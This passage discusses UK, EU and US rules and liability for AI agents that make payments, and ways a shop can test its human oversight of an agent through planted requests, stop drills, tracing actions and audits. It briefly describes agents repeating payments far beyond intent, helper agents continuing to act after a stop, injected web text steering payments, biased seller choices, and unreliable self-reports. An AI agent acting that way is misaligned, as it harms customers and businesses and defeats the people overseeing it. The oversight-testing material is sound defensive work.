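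Whether an agent's provider needs FCA authorisation depends on what the agent does. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions. An agent that only compares kettle prices would probably need none. If an update lets it move money from a customer's bank account or arrange a loan to buy the kettle, its provider may need authorisation, even if it still markets the agent as a shopping assistant. The FCA says it will use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without permission.

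A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether the firm builds it or buys it. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, in real time and under stress. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, they must also avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers and give customers the information they need.

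The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. A bank that deals with a customer's agent should work out how to recognise it as an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The bank should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what it would be liable for if it did.

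A spending limit and a help line would not give consumers full control. According to Mondaq, an FCA report warns that agents designed or funded by firms with commercial interests may favour certain sellers without the customer realising. A customer who capped spending at $50 could still pay $50 for a kettle that sells elsewhere for $40. Sellers might also tailor their offers to pass an agent's filters while technically disclosing everything the rules require.

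### How far financial firms let agents act

Most British financial firms that use agents still keep them on a short lead. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026, of which 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these results:

| What firms reported | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
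| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Agents support people's decisions | 80% |
| Agents carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Agents need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |
| Use or plan agents for any one sensitive activity, such as payments or trades | At most 9% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two. However, the 46 percent whose agents act within set rules may include some whose agents run for long periods without anyone watching, because a rule can allow a great deal. Because the survey counts only firms, it doesn't show how much work the two most permissive ones have delegated.

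A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would be 58 percent of all the firms surveyed. This seems to contradict the survey above, but the two covered different firms, and "autonomy" probably includes much more than "broad autonomy". An agent that pays approved suppliers within a daily limit could count as autonomous in the Cloud Security Alliance survey but not as broadly autonomous in the other.

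The British survey also found that 94 percent of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half said they kept monitoring their AI systems or reviewed them periodically.

### Who bears the loss from an unintended payment

Suppose one of the shop's customers asks her own agent to buy a $40 kettle, and it buys a $400 coffee machine from another seller. Whether her bank has to refund her depends largely on whether she "authorised" the payment.

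In Britain and the EU, a customer authorises a payment by consenting to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a thief used the customer's card or log-in, she may have to bear the first £35 of the loss in Britain or €50 in the EU, or all of it if she was grossly negligent. A record of a successful log-in does not necessarily prove that she consented.

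The bank could argue that she consented when she connected the agent to her account, and she could answer that she consented only to a kettle. Consent can cover a series of payments, but lawmakers were not thinking of software that chooses what to buy. In March, Payment Expert (2026) reported that questions about consent and liability for such payments were still unresolved across the industry, and the FCA said it would consider whether the rules need to change.

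In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under it, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. Under the official commentary, if a consumer gives somebody, such as a relative, access to an account and that person spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

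It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person" here, but the customer probably bears the loss either way. If the agent is treated like the relative, it only went beyond its permission. If it is her tool, she started the transfer herself.

| What happens | Britain and the EU | United States, bank account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals her log-in | The bank refunds most or all of the loss | The bank refunds all but $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning of the theft; she can lose more if she is slower |
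| Her agent buys the wrong thing | Disputed, because it depends on what she consented to | Probably her loss |
| Hidden text on a web page makes her agent pay a criminal | Unsettled | Unsettled; she could argue that the criminal started the transfer |
| Her agent keeps paying after she tells the bank to stop it | The bank should refund later payments | The bank should refund later payments |

Returning the coffee machine may be easier than arguing with the bank. Consumers in Britain and the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, which passes some of the cost of the agent's mistake to the seller.

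When a criminal tricks a British consumer into making a bank transfer, the sending and receiving payment firms split the refund equally, up to £85,000. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, warns that a similar rule for fraud against agents could expose payment firms to large losses, because agents can authorise many payments quickly. It suggests that payment firms consider sharing the risk by contract with the companies that develop agents.

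### When a delegated payment counts as authorised

The usual checks are designed for a person who is present. British and EU rules on "strong customer authentication" normally require two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, these must be tied to a particular amount and recipient. Pinsent Masons' *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* argues that these requirements do not suit agents making many transactions for a consumer, and predicts new rules on consent and liability.

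Payment mandates, the signed authorities described earlier, help show what the customer agreed to, but they do not settle which signature counts as consent. British and EU customers have eight weeks to claim a refund on some authorised payments, including many card payments, if they agreed to pay without knowing the exact amount and the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. A customer who signed a mandate for "a kettle, up to $400" had not agreed to an exact amount, so she might qualify if the agent paid $390 for a $40 kettle. But if the law treats the agent's later signature on the final cart as her consent, she agreed to an exact amount and cannot claim this refund.

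A business like the shop has less protection. Regulation E does not cover business accounts, and British and EU rules let banks agree to weaker terms with all but the smallest businesses. Most American business transfers fall under state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank and the shop have agreed on a reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the shop usually bears the loss even from a payment it did not authorise. The purchasing agent repeated a $300 payment until $78,000 had left the account. Every payment carried a valid key, so the shop would almost certainly bear the loss.

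The result could change if the shop and its bank had agreed on payment limits in writing. An American bank can rely on the security procedure only if it also complied with any written agreement or instruction restricting the payments it accepts. If the written limit were $60,000 a day, the bank might have to bear the $18,000 above it. A limit in the agent's prompt would not give the shop this claim, because the bank never agreed to it.

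### Accountability without the power to intervene

Regulators increasingly doubt that firms should have a person involved in every AI decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance describes a similar shift. As an AI system becomes more autonomous, people move from doing tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and observing the results, according to A&O Shearman.

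There is a good argument for making the shop's owner bear the losses. A clerk who must approve 400 actions a day will miss most of the harmful ones and cannot control how many arrive. The owner can lower the limits, hire another clerk or stop using the agent, and bearing the losses gives the owner a reason to do so. A legal duty to have a person approve the agent's actions may only lead the owner to hire a clerk for lower pay.

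The FSB thinks an overseer needs the incentive, the ability and the authority to intervene. Accountability provides only the incentive. If the owner makes the night clerk accountable for payments but doesn't let the clerk put one on hold, the clerk becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for payments they had no power to stop.

Britain's rules for senior managers partly guard against this. The FCA can act against a manager when the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position, so blame depends on what the manager could have done. It is less certain which steps are reasonable when the firm uses an AI agent. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reported that members of Parliament asked the FCA to publish detailed guidance by the end of 2026,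 including on what it expects of senior managers.

A firm can also lack power over a system it is accountable for. In the British survey, other companies supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35 percent in 2024. About a third of respondents said that limited transparency constrained their use of outside systems. The FSB's draft warns that a supplier may change the underlying model without adequate notice, and recommends contracts that give firms rights to information and audits. A large bank may be able to negotiate such rights, but a small shop probably can't, so it controls the agent mainly through its own gateway, the limits it sets and its ability to cancel the agent's keys.

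Accountability also comes too late for some of the people an agent harms. Making the owner pay for a false safety notice may prevent another, but it doesn't bring back the kettle that a customer has already thrown away. The regulators are right that a responsible manager need not approve each action, but the manager should let an agent take an irreversible action only if someone can stop it in time.

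## Testing whether the control works

The shop's list of duties lets the clerk on duty cancel the agent's keys without asking anyone, but a deputy woken at 3 a.m. may not be able to find the right password. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

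People can follow a procedure exactly without controlling the outcome. *Meaningful human involvement*, a discussion by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who weighs up the answers of successful candidates but rejects others with a click because a program gave them low scores, though the records would show a human decision in every case.

The shop can test its controls by planting dangerous requests, holding drills for stopping an agent, reconstructing past actions, and auditing actions that nobody saw.

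### Planting dangerous requests

1. Write harmless imitations of requests that would do damage, such as a payment to a changed account number or an email with the customer list attached.
2. Mark each one so that the gateway discards it even if everyone approves it, and check that this works before starting.
3. Insert them at random times where the agent's own requests enter the gateway. Planting them directly in the clerk's queue would test the clerk, but not whether the triggers send dangerous requests to the clerk at all.
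4. Record every decision, and tell the clerk immediately afterwards which request was planted.
5. Count the genuine requests that the clerk wrongly refuses too.

Airports have done this for years by adding pictures of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. The software added an item to 2.9 percent of images. At that rate, a clerk who reviews 20 requests a day would see a planted request about every two days.

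The imitations have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener can learn to look for the flaws instead of the guns. The shop could avoid such flaws by copying old genuine requests and changing one detail.

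The catch rate also depends on which errors the shop plants. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Failure rates varied widely between emails, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 8 percent of the silent defects in one task and 75 percent in another. A shop that plants only obvious errors will therefore overestimate how well its control works. It should choose the mix of errors before the test, starting with the mistakes that would cost it most.

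### What 29 out of 29 supports

Suppose the clerk refuses all 29 planted requests. If the true catch rate were 90 percent, the chance of this would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent, and any lower rate would make it smaller. The result therefore supports a catch rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. A test with 28 requests would be slightly too small to support that conclusion, even if the clerk refused them all.

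One miss weakens the claim considerably. With a true rate of 90 percent, the chance of missing no more than one is:

0.9²⁹ + 29 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.20

Confidence in the 90 percent claim drops from 95 to 80 percent. If the shop wants to keep 95 percent confidence, it can claim a catch rate of only about 85 percent. Supporting a higher rate, or allowing for misses, takes more planted requests:

| Catch rate to support, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
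|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The shop must choose the number of tests before it starts. If it planned 29 and added 17 more only after a miss, a clerk with a 90 percent catch rate would have a 7 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

A careful clerk can fail the test. One who catches 95 percent of harmful requests would miss at least one of 29 more than three times in four. The sample is also too small for comparing clerks. If three clerks share the requests, each sees about ten, and catching all ten supports a catch rate of only 74 percent. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed about 100 planted images per screener to compare screeners with even minimal reliability, and often 200 or more before using the results to send someone for retraining.

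These calculations assume that the planted requests resemble the harmful ones the agent will make. Suppose one harmful request in a hundred is of a kind the clerk never recognises. A random sample of 29 harmful requests has a 75 percent chance of including none of that kind, so the clerk could pass the test and still miss every such request, even though these may be the most harmful.

### Holding stop drills

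An unannounced drill can time each stage from the start of a fault to the agent's last action:

1. The owner picks a random hour of the week, so about three drills in four fall outside a 40-hour working week.
2. An engineer starts a harmless fault, such as repeated one-cent payments between two of the shop's own accounts, or emails to an address the shop owns.
3. An observer notes when the alarm sounds, when someone opens it, when that person decides to stop the agent, and when they send the stop.
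4. The observer watches the bank, mailbox and website until nothing more happens, and records the time of the last action.
5. The staff list any effects they could not undo.

Stephen T, a private respondent to the FSB's consultation, argued that an agent whose access tokens still work has not been deactivated. The response recommends a target time for fully deactivating an agent and its helper agents, and regular exercises like those for disaster recovery. It cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 34 percent of 230 American banking professionals named kill-switch protocols as the AI risk their institution was least prepared for.

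A few drills can't establish the longest time a stop might take. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next stop takes longer than all *n* earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1). After six drills, the chance is still one in seven, so the spending ceilings should allow for a slower stop than any the shop has timed.

### Reconstructing a past action

A person who did not set up the agent should be able to explain one of its actions:

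1. Pick an action at random from the bank statement, the sent mail or the website's history, not from the agent's own log.
2. Give the investigator an hour to find out what the agent did, what it had read, and which person or rule allowed the action.
3. Apply the working test of control, starting with who could have changed the outcome.
4. Check the answer with the person named, who may not know that they were responsible.

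The investigator should not rely only on the agent's account of its own steps. Passi and Singh warn that such accounts can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They also found that the records an investigator needs tend to be scattered across plans, tool calls and memory.

An investigator's explanation can be convincing but wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that run for many steps, suggests measuring attribution error, or how often people blame the wrong cause. The shop can do this by asking the investigator to explain a fault from a stop drill and comparing the answer with the cause, which the engineer already knows.

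### Auditing actions that nobody saw

The three tests so far could all miss a mistake that raises no alarm and never reaches a clerk. To find such mistakes, the shop can audit a random sample:

1. List the actions that no person reviewed, again using the outside systems' own records.
2. Draw a separate random sample of payments, emails and website changes. A single sample of 300 from the whole list would include only about 40 website changes.
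3. Have an auditor decide whether each action was right before reading the agent's reason for it.
4. Have a second person recheck some of them, including some the auditor passed.

If an audit finds no errors in 300 payments, the same 3/*n* rule gives 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below 1 percent. That could still mean more than one bad payment a day. The agent takes 146,000 consequential actions a year, so to rule out a disaster that happens once a year on average, the shop would have to check every action for about three years and find no such disaster. The shop needs a hard limit for any failure that must not happen even once, because no practical sample can show that the failure won't happen.

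The shop should also audit some of the requests that a clerk approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this as a way to detect rubber-stamping. It also lets the shop compare how the clerk handles planted and genuine mistakes, using a ratio from Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*:

*ρ* = miss rate on the agent's own mistakes ÷ miss rate on planted mistakes

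If the clerk misses 5 percent of the planted mistakes and 15 percent of the agent's own, the ratio of the two miss rates, *ρ*, is 3, and the real catch rate is 85 percent rather than the 95 percent measured on planted mistakes. A ratio near 1 suggests that the planted requests are a fair test. Ghanem proposes the ratio but reports no new experiment, and a small shop may find too few genuine mistakes to estimate it well.

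### Signs of failing control

Between tests, the shop can watch for signs of trouble, though each may have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What may be wrong | What else it may mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short review times | The clerk approves without reading | The requests are simple, or the screen is clear | Plant a request of the same kind |
| Refusals that never change an outcome | The agent gets the same result another way, or a manager overrules the clerk | The agent found an acceptable alternative | Follow each refusal to the bank statement or mailbox |
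| Alerts nobody opens | Staff have learned to ignore them | A second alert already told them | Trigger one alert alone and time the response |
| Growing exceptions | People are loosening rules to avoid interruptions | The shop has more suppliers or products | See whether each exception has a reason, an owner and an end date |
| Stops that leave actions running | The shop missed a key, a scheduled task or a helper agent | The agent is finishing a step, as planned | See whether each action began before the stop |

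Activity on the screen is a poor measure of attention. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 62 percent of their time not typing in tasks where they resolved a silent defect, compared with 43 percent in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking when they weren't typing.

Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. To apply this test, the shop needs to estimate how many errors the machine made. If the clerk approved all 600 requests in a month and 2 percent of them, or 12, were harmful, a clerk who caught even half of harmful requests would almost certainly have refused some.

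### When people expect to be tested

Planted requests may overstate the catch rate, because clerks who know about them may read more carefully than usual. The airport results partly support this concern. The screeners knew that the planted images measured their performance, and they did better on them than in covert tests, where they caught 79 percent of the real prohibited items that people tried to carry through security. The real items may have been harder to see, so knowing about the test may not explain the whole gap.

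But screeners who did well on planted images also did better in the covert tests. Those whose planted catch rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Planted requests can therefore show whether one arrangement works better than another, even if the catch rate they produce is too high.

The objection is strongest against an announced test week, because everyone can relax afterwards. If planted requests arrive at random all year, clerks take the extra care as part of their ordinary work, which is one reason airports use planted tests. The shop should tell its clerks that it plants requests but not when. It should also run occasional covert tests from outside, such as having an accountant send a false invoice from an unfamiliar address. Otherwise clerks may learn to recognise planted requests, or relax once they learn that a suspicious request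 was not planted.

Penalties would distort the results further, because a clerk who fears missing a planted request may refuse anything unusual. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people's careers not suffer when they overrule a system, including where managers measure how much work they get through. The shop likewise should not penalise clerks who take time to check.

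### Auditing the purchasing agent

Suppose the shop has put its limits and confirmed account numbers in the gateway. A clerk reviews the 20 riskiest actions each day and publishes website changes in a batch each morning. An automated reviewer checks the rest. The accountant plants one request a day for 87 days, 29 of each type, and runs the other tests over the same period:

| Test | Payments | Emails | Website changes |
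|---|---|---|---|
| Planted requests stopped | 29 of 29 | 19 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| Drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday | Last payment after 4 minutes | Last email after 52 minutes | Nothing reached customers |
| Past actions traced to the right person | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Errors in a random sample of 300 | 4 unnecessary purchases | 9 misleading messages | 3 wrong prices, all approved in batches |

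**The payment control catches wrong recipients and amounts, but not unnecessary purchases.** The gateway or the clerk stopped every planted payment with a wrong account number, an inflated amount or a duplicate invoice. None of the planted payments tested whether the shop needed the goods. The random audit found four payments in 300 for goods it didn't need, or 1.3 percent, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.4 percent. At that rate, about two of the 135 payments a day that no person sees are unnecessary, costing roughly $540. The agent can keep paying confirmed suppliers, but the gateway should compare its orders with recent sales.

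**The shop does not have meaningful control over the agent's emails.** None of the planted emails reached a clerk, because no trigger selected them, and the automated reviewer allowed ten. In the drill, the deputy cancelled the agent's keys, but two helper agents were still logged in to the shared mailbox and kept sending emails. The investigator also could not always tell the agent's messages from the staff's. Until the shop gives the agent its own log-in and can end every session, the agent should only draft emails for staff to send.

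**The control on website changes is good enough for price changes if the shop adds one more limit.** The clerk's one miss was a $40 kettle priced at $4 in a batch of 50 changes. The result supports a catch rate of about 85 percent, short of the shop's target of 90. Retraining the clerk may not help much. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between recent security training and falling for a simulated phishing email, and that training people after they clicked reduced failures by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The shop should instead have the gateway hold any price cut of more than 30 percent for separate approval, then test the clerk again with another 29 planted requests. A person should still publish each safety notice individually.

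These verdicts apply only to the agent the accountant tested. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. The shop should therefore repeat the tests whenever it changes the agent's model, even if the new model seems equally accurate.
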